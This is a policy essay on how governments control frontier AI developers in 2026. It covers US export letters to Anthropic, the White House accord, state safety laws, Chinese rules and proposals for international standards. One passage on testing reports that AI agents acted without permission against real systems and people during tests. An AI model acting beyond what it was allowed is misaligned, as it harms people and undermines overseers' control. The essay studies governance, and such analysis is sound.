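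The release had conditions. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that the letter of 30 June based the decision on Anthropic's promises to detect and report security risks, to disclose malicious use of the models, and to work with the government on how to release current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic also publicly committed to giving the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to setting aside computing power for government testing and research.

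Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quoted Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Less than a month earlier, the president had issued an order stating that it created no requirement for government approval.

### Is using a model an export?

The letter of 12 June was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a certain kind of export. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Those letters usually concern particular customers, and the 12 June letter was the first to cover every foreigner in the world.

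Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Mayer Brown, accepts that the worry about foreign intelligence services had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do. But the regulation covers countries such as China and Russia, while the letter applied equally to Canadians and Russians.

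It is also unclear whether the law covers AI models. The law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, such as plans for a missile engine. To apply that definition to Fable 5, Commerce would have to name a controlled item that the model is needed to make or use, and the letter named none.

The hardest question for the government is whether anyone exports anything when a foreigner types a prompt and reads the answer. American law treats some disclosures inside the country as exports. An engineer in California who shows controlled source code to a Russian colleague, for example, makes a "deemed export" to Russia. But that engineer has released the code itself, and a user of Fable 5 never sees the model's code or trained parameters. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote access to software in the cloud is not an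 export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought it lacked that power.

Commerce could reply that access lets outsiders copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the rules on deemed exports exclude finished programs, even though skilled programmers can sometimes work backwards from them to the source code. The comparison is reasonable but may understate the government's case, since Anthropic itself has repeatedly accused Chinese laboratories of distilling its models.

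A customer that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The department lifted the controls a week later. The legal doubts had done little to protect Anthropic, which obeyed within hours and got its models back by negotiating. The company had also confidentially filed to go public, which probably made a long fight with the government unattractive. In practice, a home government may have much more power over a developer than a court would uphold.

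### From one company to the whole industry

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, it limited the initial release to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It did so because officials asked, not because an export control required it. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

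Several commentators concluded that the United States now, in effect, licensed frontier models. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, had wondered whether Anthropic was a special case and concluded from the treatment of OpenAI that it was not. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the supposedly voluntary programme as involuntary pre-approval. The Center for American Progress, which shares little of that think tank's politics, agreed, arguing that the controls on Anthropic served as an implicit threat to any developer that might refuse a request.

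The wording of the order counts against this, as does the fact that OpenAI broke no law by planning an open launch. The documented cases also involve only two companies in one summer. Still, from 12 to 30 June Anthropic needed an actual licence, and OpenAI waited for permission that it had no formal duty to seek. The word "licensing" may even be too generous, because OpenAI had neither the published criteria of an ordinary licensing system nor the right to appeal that usually comes with one.

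The voluntary framework could have settled some of this. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly finished it in early August but did not publish it. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to release it, in a letter published by ARI (2026). A month later it was still secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic questions that remained unclear, such as which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second matters particularly for the spread of standards, because a foreign government that cannot test a model has to rely on American judgements about it.

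On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed an accord at the White House. The companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", to have an independent outside auditor assess whether the controls work, and to each set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text leaves open the possibility that these steps will later become law.

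The White House announced the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timeline for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same day. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

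An auditor checks a company against a standard, so if each company writes its own minimum standards, six auditors could approve six quite different sets of controls. Bank supervisors could compare banks because the Basel Committee had defined capital for all of them.

### California, New York and the fight over pre-emption

American states can also regulate developers, and California is in an unusually strong position because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered there. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models fully and imposed duties on companies that supply computing power. A year later he signed a much lighter law, SB 53. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December 2025. New York is home to fewer frontier developers, so it acts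 mostly as a host government.

Both laws require large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce the risk of catastrophic harm. Such harm includes help with biological or chemical weapons, serious cyberattacks, and crimes that an AI system commits with little human control. CSIS found that state laws and bills set the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 or 100 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report serious incidents. New York gives them 72 hours, while California's deadline depends on the incident's severity. Unlike the RAISE Act, SB 53 also protects whistleblowers.

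Neither California's nor New York's law requires an outside audit. Earlier versions of both bills required one, but legislators removed the requirement, in New York after fierce opposition. In 2026 Illinois approved a bill, SB 315, that requires third-party audits. The White House accord now calls for six companies to accept outside audits voluntarily.

Congress could override these laws by passing a federal one, which lawyers call pre-emption. In 2025 it considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. That December Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. The order also required the Commerce Department to list such laws by March 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*.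 But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and on 20 March the White House asked Congress for legislation.

By June, Congress had not passed any law pre-empting state AI laws. Pillsbury (2026), an American law firm, described a bipartisan discussion draft that would have temporarily pre-empted certain ones. The Justice Department had also joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. That case does not directly concern SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and both remained law.

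### How China controls its developers

Chinese developers face more detailed rules, most of which are public. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued interim measures on generative AI in 2023. Any model offered to the public must reflect "core socialist values", and its developer must enter it in a public registry of algorithms before launch. *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes how these broad requirements become technical ones.

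The most specific requirements are in TC260-003, a standard for filtering training data, scoring a model's answers and responding to sensitive questions. Before using a source of training data, a developer must sample 4,000 items from it. If more than 200 of them (5%) contain "illegal and negative" information, the developer must blacklist the source.

A sample of 4,000 distinguishes fairly reliably between sources just above and just below the 5% limit. If 6% of a source is unacceptable, a random sample will contain about 240 such items, give or take 15, and the source will almost always fail. If 4% is unacceptable, the sample will contain about 160, and the source will almost always pass. But the limit applies to the share of unacceptable items, so a source with ten million documents could pass with 400,000 unacceptable ones. Developers therefore still have to filter the data and check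 what the model produces. The limit is also much more precise than the category it applies to, since officials can change what counts as "negative" without changing the 5% figure.

Developers must also suspend users who repeatedly try to make a model break the rules, and other standards require labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Some of these provisions deal with ordinary problems such as fraud or harm to children. But Wong and Fedasiuk argue that Chinese regulators have so far treated model safety mainly as a way to protect the regime. For example, one official think tank's safety benchmark has a category for politically sensitive content such as territorial claims and historical events.

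The registry can work as a licensing system. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, calls it one and says it gives the government a veto over which AI products its citizens can use. The institute warns that American vetting before release could move in the same direction, because officials who can block a company's revenue can demand almost anything in return for approval. Chinese developers can currently read most of the rules but have little protection against how officials apply them, while American developers can go to court but may not know what the government wants until it sends them a letter.

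Registration is a condition for serving the Chinese public, so in principle China could also impose it on foreign developers as a host. It has more power over Chinese companies because they depend on their home market and often release the same models abroad. DeepSeek's models refuse to discuss the events of 4 June 1989, when the army crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square. Wong and Fedasiuk write that the political slant remains even when researchers download the models and remove the basic filters, because it comes from the training data.

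The Chinese government also controls what its companies may sell abroad. In August 2020, when the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added personalised recommendation algorithms to its list of technologies that need an export licence. ByteDance could no longer sell TikTok together with its algorithm unless Chinese officials agreed. The published rule covered a whole category of technology, but given its timing, it was almost certainly aimed at ByteDance.

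Export licences are less useful for models whose parameters are already public. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its parameters. The Chinese government can decide what goes into an open-weight model or forbid its release, but after release it could not withdraw the model worldwide the way the American government withdrew Fable 5.

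### Security, content and safety

Both governments can make their developers do a great deal. They have used this power mainly to keep capabilities away from rivals, to secure military uses or to control political content. They have used it less often to impose rules meant to prevent accidents and catastrophic misuse, which other governments might want to adopt.

| Measure | Legal force | Can other governments read it? | Main purpose |
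|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department letter, June 2026 | Binding on Anthropic until lifted | Yes, after Bloomberg published it | Keeping capabilities from foreign intelligence services |
| Federal testing framework | Voluntary | No | Cybersecurity |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Yes | Control of models inside companies |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Binding on large developers | Yes | Preventing catastrophic harm |
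| Chinese registration and TC260-003 | Required to serve the Chinese public | Yes | Mostly political and other content |

The 8% capital ratio was easy to copy because any government could write it into its own rules and any supervisor could calculate it. The American threshold for a covered frontier model is classified, so no other government can adopt it. Only a government with a frontier developer of its own could send a letter like the June one. China's sampling rule is easy to copy but useful mainly to a government that wants to restrict the same kinds of information.

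The state laws are better candidates for international standards. CSIS found that their main elements, a published safety framework with risk assessment and mitigation, also appear in the European Union's code of practice and in commitments AI companies made in Seoul in 2024. But California cannot require export licences or negotiate treaties. The federal government can do both, but it has spent much of its effort trying to override state laws.

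The June dispute led to one proposal that could become a safety standard. Developers had no common way to judge how serious it is when someone gets around a model's safeguards, and officials had no agreed point at which to step in. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began drafting a scale based on four criteria: how much capability the user gains, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would still take, and how easily others could find the method. Anthropic hopes this work will lead to rules for the whole industry and perhaps a template for international coordination. When Anthropic published the proposal on 30 June, the scale was unfinished and no government had adopted it.

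## Do other countries have reason to copy the home governments' AI rules?

Any government can write a law similar to California's on safety frameworks, but it needs a reason to do so. Simmons asked whether other countries would gain by copying each financial rule, and whether their refusal would harm the dominant centre. She thought this approach might also work in other fields, such as environmental and labour regulation. She did not apply it to AI, so the comparisons below extend her argument.

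They treat the United States as the dominant centre because it is the larger of the two homes of frontier AI. They are also partly hypothetical, because the federal government has mostly relied on voluntary arrangements, so some of these subjects have no binding American rule to copy.

| Rule | Who gains from a lax version | Who is hurt | Closest financial case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Companies that save on security, and governments that want to steal the model | The developer, its home country and anyone the thief attacks | Bank capital |
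| Safeguards against misuse | Suppliers that serve customers whom others refuse | Victims of cyberattacks and other crimes, in any country | Money laundering |
| Published safety frameworks | Developers that want to keep their methods private | Customers and governments that want to compare developers | Accounting for share listings |
| Government testing before release | Developers that want to release sooner | Mostly the country that does not test | Information sharing between securities regulators |

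### Security of model weights

A model's weights are its trained parameters, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so their weights are targets for thieves ranging from amateur hackers to governments. A thief could remove the safeguards and would not face the legal and commercial pressures that make developers careful. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a theft could also erase years of a country's technological lead.

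If an American developer runs its models in a foreign data centre, weak security there can do serious harm in the United States. The developer also has a reason to insist on good security, since it could lose its most valuable asset. Governments that want foreign developers to use their countries' data centres have a reason too, because good security makes foreign companies more willing to do business there. They are in much the same position as a government whose banks met the 8% capital ratio.

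Market pressure is probably not enough, though. A developer loses money if someone steals its weights, but it does not bear the harm the thief then does to others, so it is likely to spend too little on security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers have promised to protect their weights against criminal groups and insiders, while others have made no public promises. Security is also hard for outsiders to check, just as they could not easily tell whether a supervisor enforced the Basel rules. *AI Security Priorities* proposes hardware that would protect the weights and could help countries verify each other's promises about where a model runs.

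Weight security would belong with money laundering if developers began to choose cheap, poorly guarded data centres and their customers did not mind. If stolen weights turned out to give thieves little more than they could already download for free, it would belong with accounting. No case of weight theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, so the harm one would do is hard to estimate.

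### Safeguards against misuse

Developers try to prevent misuse by training models to refuse dangerous requests, filtering what users type and closing some accounts. A country can profit from being lax about these safeguards. Simmons gives the example of a drug that American regulators have not approved. If Mexican officials consider it safe, they have good reason to allow its sale, especially since Americans cannot buy it at home. An AI supplier could profit in the same way from customers whom American developers turn away. If those customers use the supplier's model for cyberattacks, many of the victims may be American.

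A small country can offer bank secrecy by passing a law, but only a country with a capable developer can produce a frontier model without safeguards. The American government would therefore have few governments to persuade, most importantly China's. Open-weight models weaken this advantage. As Haggard and McKinney (2026) point out in *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia*, anyone can strip the safety training out of a published model. Someone could then offer the altered model from almost anywhere.

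*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) names the FATF as a model for an organisation that would monitor countries with incentives to undercut each other's AI rules. It also mentions that future regulations might limit access to powerful AI in countries that govern it badly. Much like the FATF's list, such limits would give governments a reason to copy a rule that would otherwise cost them business. The American government has not used its power this way. When it cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models in June, the order covered Canadians and Russians alike, so even a country that had copied every American rule would have lost access.

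If banks, hospitals and other large customers refused to buy poorly guarded models, laxity would no longer be profitable and the case would look more like bank capital. If evidence showed that safeguards prevent little harm, the case would look more like information sharing, where neither side has much reason to act. Anthropic made a similar argument about the weakness in Fable 5.

### Safety frameworks and government testing

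Once a developer has written a safety framework for California, it can publish the same document everywhere at almost no extra cost. Other governments and customers can then read it, and a developer that publishes nothing may look worse. But Americans would lose little if a French or Korean developer did not publish one. The SEC took roughly this view of other countries' accounting rules.

The incentive is weaker than in accounting. Daimler-Benz gained access to American investors by adopting American accounting rules, but a safety framework brings no such clear reward. If customers and investors ignored the frameworks, copying the rules would bring almost no gain. If a developer without a framework caused serious damage in the United States, American officials would have reason to press other governments to require one, and the case would resemble that of bank capital rules.

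It is harder to say whether other countries have reason to copy government testing. CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also cover testing after release, and developers may hand over versions with reduced safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Other governments can copy the practice but not the tests themselves, because the federal framework is secret. Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not disclose even the metrics.

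Singapore has made its own arrangements with developers. It signed a memorandum with Microsoft in June (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*) and another with Anthropic in October. Anthropic promised technical exchanges with the government to evaluate its models (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*).

These resemble the memoranda that the SEC began signing with foreign regulators in 1986, which stated what each side intended to share but were not legally binding. Simmons argues that those agreements worked because each regulator needed information from the other. Singapore has less to offer in return. A developer may want Singapore's goodwill and customers, but it does not need Singapore's information to sell a model.

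Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand a model, so its testing depends on the consent of others. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model in September. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason as "because they're American companies".

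The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute would keep its early access (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

This episode does not fit the table well. In Simmons's framework, the dominant centre may suffer when other countries refuse to copy its rules. Here the centre objected when an ally did the same thing as the centre, or at least when the ally might do it first.

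Most countries would harm only themselves by not testing, since the United States runs its own tests. That could change if testing itself became dangerous. In July 2026, the British institute and two developers reported that AI agents had acted without permission against real systems and people during tests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute counted nineteen such events in ten test runs. If a careless test in one country could damage computers in another, the United States would have a reason to want common rules for testing. Securities regulators became more interested in wider agreements for a similar reason after Barings collapsed.

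### Why a country without a developer has less to gain

The Australian central banker's reason for following the Basel standard was that Australian banks might otherwise look inferior. A country with no frontier developer has no company in that position. If Kenya copied California's law word for word, a Kenyan hospital that uses an American model would still have the same model, and its patients would have no new reason to trust it. The law also wouldn't help a Kenyan frontier developer sell abroad, because Kenya has no such developer. Buyers can also test a model directly, and what they learn applies in every country where the developer sells it.

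Some countries have a weaker version of the Australian motive. Those that want to host other companies' models can gain from secure data centres. South Korea is building large models of its own and may want foreign customers to trust them. Haggard and McKinney advise Americans to present safety measures in Seoul and Tokyo as a way to make Korean and Japanese AI easier to export. Both work for an organisation that promotes AI diplomacy, and one previously spent 25 years in the State Department. Their advice implies that neither government would adopt the measures simply because Washington had.

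Officials may also copy rules to improve their own reputation or because they meet foreign colleagues who favour those rules, as Jones found among bank regulators. Kenyan officials could meet such colleagues through the international network of AI testing bodies to which Kenya belongs. But in banking, these motives operated alongside pressure from lenders, and it is not clear that they would be strong enough alone.

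### Rules that travel inside a product

A home government's rule can also affect people in other countries whose governments haven't copied it. Suppose the American government required OpenAI to train its models to refuse requests for help with biological weapons. OpenAI would probably train one model and sell it everywhere. A user in Nairobi would then get the same refusal as a user in Chicago without Kenya needing to pass a law.

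Banking is only partly comparable to AI. American capital rules protect people abroad who keep their money in an American bank, but not the customers of local banks, so other governments had to adopt the Basel standard to protect those customers. Few countries have a local supplier of frontier AI. A country without one has less reason to copy a rule, but more of its people use models that another government regulates.

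China has already shown that a country's rules can reach users elsewhere, since DeepSeek's models carry a political slant from their training even when people run them abroad. But the rule has to change the model itself, and Schwab and colleagues describe a debate about how often AI rules do this. A developer can sell the same model in two countries and provide detailed safety documents in only one. It can also vary filters by country if they run on its own servers. A rule that requires different training is more likely to reach everyone, because training a second version is expensive.

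Even then, the protection depends on the home government keeping the rule. If the United States dropped it, developers could remove the safeguard everywhere at once, and Kenya would have no law of its own to fall back on. Customers can also switch to a supplier from a country with different rules, or modify an open-weight model.

Many questions about AI concern who is liable for harm and how people use a model, and training the model cannot settle them. If a model suggests the wrong dose and a Kenyan patient is hurt, someone has to decide whether the hospital, the software company or the developer pays. A developer also cannot build in a rule about which decisions a hospital must leave to a doctor, because the model cannot detect who reads its answer or what they do with it.

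Local rules often depend on local institutions too, which makes them hard to replace with an American law. A Brazilian resolution requires courts to report harmful incidents involving generative AI within 72 hours. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates expects the financial firms it supervises to have outside experts review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year.

### What twenty jurisdictions have done

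Schwab and colleagues collected rules like these from twenty "AI middle powers", which they define as jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but matter as markets or rule-makers. The twenty are the European Union, France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom in Europe; Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in Asia and the Pacific; Israel and the United Arab Emirates in the Middle East; Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa in Africa; and Brazil, Canada, Chile and Peru in the Americas. A country counted as hosting a frontier developer if a company based there had trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. By outside estimates, Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada had not done so.

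The researchers chose the countries to cover every region and took account of the languages they could read, so the sample was not random. They scored the countries on six measures, including economic weight, defence and computing infrastructure, to check that the sample was varied enough. The scores ran from 3.42 for Kenya to 8.15 for France. The results describe these twenty jurisdictions and may not hold for the many smaller countries outside the sample.

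Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched for laws, bills, official guidance and national strategies. They included a document if it defined general-purpose AI, or a type of it such as generative AI, or if it dealt with risks specific to such models. From each one they extracted the provisions on four subjects:

- assessing risks to a whole sector or society
- evaluating models and checking claims about them
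- prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and detecting violations
- reporting serious incidents

The researchers usually counted each section of a document as one provision and recorded its legal force and who had to comply. They also recorded when a search found nothing. Claude Opus, an AI model, helped extract about 80% of the records, and a researcher checked each of these against the original text. Outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction. The study leaves out defence and national security, so it would miss many rules of the kind the American government has been most active in making.

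Schwab and colleagues found 382 provisions, of which 85 (22%) were legally binding. The EU and Brazil had more than half of these, with 26 and 18, followed by the United Kingdom with 12 and South Korea with 8. The researchers count ten jurisdictions with no binding provisions. The ten seem to include the United Arab Emirates, whose only two binding provisions apply in a financial free zone in Dubai.

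Very few binding provisions apply to the companies that build models. Only six of the 136 provisions on evaluation are binding, and two of those apply to developers, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's Framework Act. (The study's abstract says no jurisdiction outside the EU has a binding evaluation duty for developers, which contradicts its findings about South Korea.) California's law had required developers to report serious incidents since January, but by the end of July this requirement had not spread to any country in the sample outside the EU.

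The study cannot fully show whom these jurisdictions copied, because it excluded American and Chinese documents and recorded references only between documents in the sample. It does contain some signs of borrowing from the EU, one possible link to California and no clear sign of borrowing from China.

The term "general-purpose AI" comes from EU law, and eight documents refer to the AI Act or its 2026 amendment, although some of these are probably the EU's own. The possible link to California is South Korea's threshold of 10^26 operations, which California also uses to define a frontier model. The EU's threshold is 10^25, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be presumed to pose a systemic risk in the EU but would fall outside the Korean category. Haggard and McKinney also say that Korea's decrees match California's rules in some important ways. These similarities don't prove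 that Korean officials copied California, and Korea adds two further conditions, on how advanced a model is and how severe its risks are.

China's absence is easier to explain because its rules suit a political system that most of these countries do not share. Haggard and McKinney expect other countries not to copy those rules. They think the US government has not produced a framework that others can adopt either, in its case by choice.

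These jurisdictions mostly drew on their own existing institutions and rules. About four in five of the 144 public bodies that Schwab and colleagues identified existed before they took on AI work, and a quarter of the documents cover a single sector such as finance, health or elections. Draft laws in Kenya and Nigeria would have a regulator accredit AI auditors, an approach that Schwab and colleagues trace to financial and standards regulation. Of the 127 prohibitions in the sample, 90 concern how people use AI and only 24 concern what a system can do. Rules about use cannot come built into an American or Chinese product.

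Within six years of the Basel Accord, almost every country in the BIS survey reported a similar approach to bank capital. AI rules have not spread in the same way, but the comparison is not entirely fair. Banking regulators had a clear international standard to copy, whereas California's AI law was only seven months old when the researchers stopped collecting data, and the federal tests were secret. More governments might copy an American rule if there were a clear one.

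It is also hard to tell how much the lack of a domestic developer matters. South Korea, which is building large models, is the only country in the sample to have passed binding duties on developers independently of the EU. But Canada and France have developers and have not done so, while Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted some of the most demanding bills. One possible reason is that a country has little to lose from strict rules on developers when all of them are foreign. None of the four bills had passed by the end of July, and each would have to bind companies that could stop selling in that country.

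## Is a standard easier to agree when only two governments matter?

A Chilean or Kenyan law on AI developers has to bind companies in other countries. The American and Chinese governments can give orders directly to most of those companies, so one agreement between the two might do more than twenty separate laws. But such an agreement may not be easier to reach than one among many countries.

A standard is harder to agree when there are more parties, because any of them can reject it. If each government independently had an 80% chance of accepting a proposal, two governments would both accept it 64% of the time, but eleven would all accept it only about 9% of the time. In practice, governments' decisions affect each other. The eleven countries of the G-10 agreed on bank capital in 1987 largely because the United States and Britain had already settled most of the terms. That still supports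 the case for small numbers, since the essential bargain had only two parties.

The two governments would also have few companies to inspect. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek produced 58 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 61%. Each government could keep inspectors permanently at its own handful of developers.

Other countries would gain little by refusing to join. About 82% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and China, so a developer that moved to a country with lax rules would have trouble finding enough chips there.

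That last advantage may fade. According to estimates in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years. Frontier development may stay concentrated, but companies in many countries would be able to afford to train models capable enough to help with a serious cyberattack.

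### Three groupings of safety institutes

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groups of countries that could write standards for frontier AI. Their AI safety institutes, government bodies with technical staff, would do much of this writing. Britain's AI Security Institute is one, and CAISI grew out of another. The paper rates each group on how quickly it could respond to changes in AI, how legitimate its standards would seem, and how much expertise it would have.

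| Grouping | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten countries and the EU that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| Members of the global standards bodies' joint AI committee | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

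These ratings are informed judgements, but they suggest that the number of parties is not decisive. The United States and China could negotiate alone, yet the paper expects eleven Seoul signatories to work faster because they are allies with similar views on safety and civil liberties. American officials suspect China of trying to manipulate international organisations, and China might not want to join a forum made up mostly of American allies. Size does seem to matter in larger groups. The global committee, which had 39 participating members in 2024, typically revises a standard only every five years.

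The paper gives a more hopeful account of what would happen after an agreement. It predicts that standards backed by the two largest AI powers would spread to other countries, especially if leading experts from both had written them. It suggests starting with fairly modest subjects, such as incident response, which could build trust between the two governments, and leaves common safety thresholds to the like-minded group.

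### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed a way for a small group of countries to start a standard and draw others in. A new International AI Organization would certify whole jurisdictions, leaving companies and models to national regulators. It would work roughly like this:

1. The organisation writes minimum standards together with national regulators.
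2. Each member puts them into its own law. In one version, a member would license models trained with more than 10^24 computing operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.
3. The organisation checks whether the country has passed the necessary laws and can enforce them. If so, it certifies the country.
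4. Members refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They can also refuse to export AI chips and models to those jurisdictions.
5. In a stronger version, a country has to put these trade restrictions into its own law before it can be certified.

Suppose a South Korean carmaker uses a Korean AI model to design its brakes. If South Korea lost its certification, the carmaker could no longer sell those cars in member countries. The carmaker, which does not develop AI itself, would have a strong reason to lobby its government for better regulation.

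Much of this comes from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits how well governments oversee their airlines and airports. It cannot ground a plane, but national governments act on its standards. American regulators can bar a country's airlines from the United States if its government does not meet them, and China recognises foreign pilots' licences only if they satisfy ICAO's minimum requirements. The idea of checking results as well as laws comes from finance, where the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) assesses whether each country achieves eleven specific outcomes in fighting money laundering.

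Certifying countries also helps protect trade secrets. American officials would inspect OpenAI, Chinese officials would inspect Alibaba, and the international organisation would mainly examine the two regulators. A small country without enough experts could ask the organisation to inspect companies on its behalf.

The fifth step is meant to solve a common problem with sanctions. A country that stops trading with a rule-breaker loses business, so each country would rather leave the punishment to others. If every member has already written the ban into law, a member has to make a political effort to avoid enforcing it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this stronger version would be harder to start, and warn that if a key country left, others might follow until the arrangement became much weaker or collapsed.

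The precedents are encouraging but hard to interpret. By the FATF's own figures, 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but Trager and colleagues note that it is hard to measure whether money laundering has fallen. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft presumably explain much of the decline.

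AI is also harder to trace than aircraft. Airport officials know where a plane came from, but if a Polish company uses a Chinese open-weight model to write part of its software, the finished product may contain no sign of it. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to evolve. They also expected the computing threshold to change, and California and South Korea now use 10^26 operations, a hundred times higher.

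### How many models would a standard cover?

The 2025 counts of notable models give a rough idea of how much each government's participation matters. Of the 89 models in the country figures, 50 came from the United States, 30 from China and 9 from everywhere else. The table assumes that every developer follows the standards its home government adopts and ignores all others. The last column repeats the calculation using Epoch AI's estimate of where AI computing power has gone since 2022.

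| Who adopts the standard | Models covered | Share of models | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 50 | 56% | 72% |
| China alone | 30 | 34% | 10% |
| Both | 80 | 90% | 82% |
| Everyone except China | 59 | 66% | 90% |
| Everyone except the United States | 39 | 44% | 28% |
| Everyone except these two | 9 | 10% | 18% |

A standard that every country except South Korea adopted would still cover 94% of the models. Without the United States, it would cover less than half of the models and less than half of the computing power. Without China, it would miss a large share of the models but a much smaller share of the computing power, so the United States probably has the stronger position of the two.

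The value of partial coverage depends on the kind of harm. A developer might lose control of its own AI agents during testing. Each developer that takes precautions makes such an accident less likely, so a standard that covers two-thirds of models might remove roughly two-thirds of that risk. But a criminal can choose the model with the weakest safeguards, so covering even 90% of models might do little to prevent misuse if one of the remaining models is good enough for the attack.

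### What each government can block

The case against a two-government agreement rests on the same figures. A large group can proceed without a reluctant member, and the Seoul signatories could write a useful standard without Canada, but not without the United States. The certification scheme would also be hard to start if the United States opposed it, because its members would have to refuse products made with most of the world's leading models. Either government can therefore demand major concessions in return for its consent, or refuse to agree.

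Trager and colleagues think the major powers' interests differ more on AI than they did on nuclear energy, where the countries with nuclear weapons all wanted to stop others from acquiring them. On AI, a government may see international inspections as a way to learn what its rival's best companies can do. The small number of companies helps less than it first appears, because each one holds secrets that its home government badly wants to keep.

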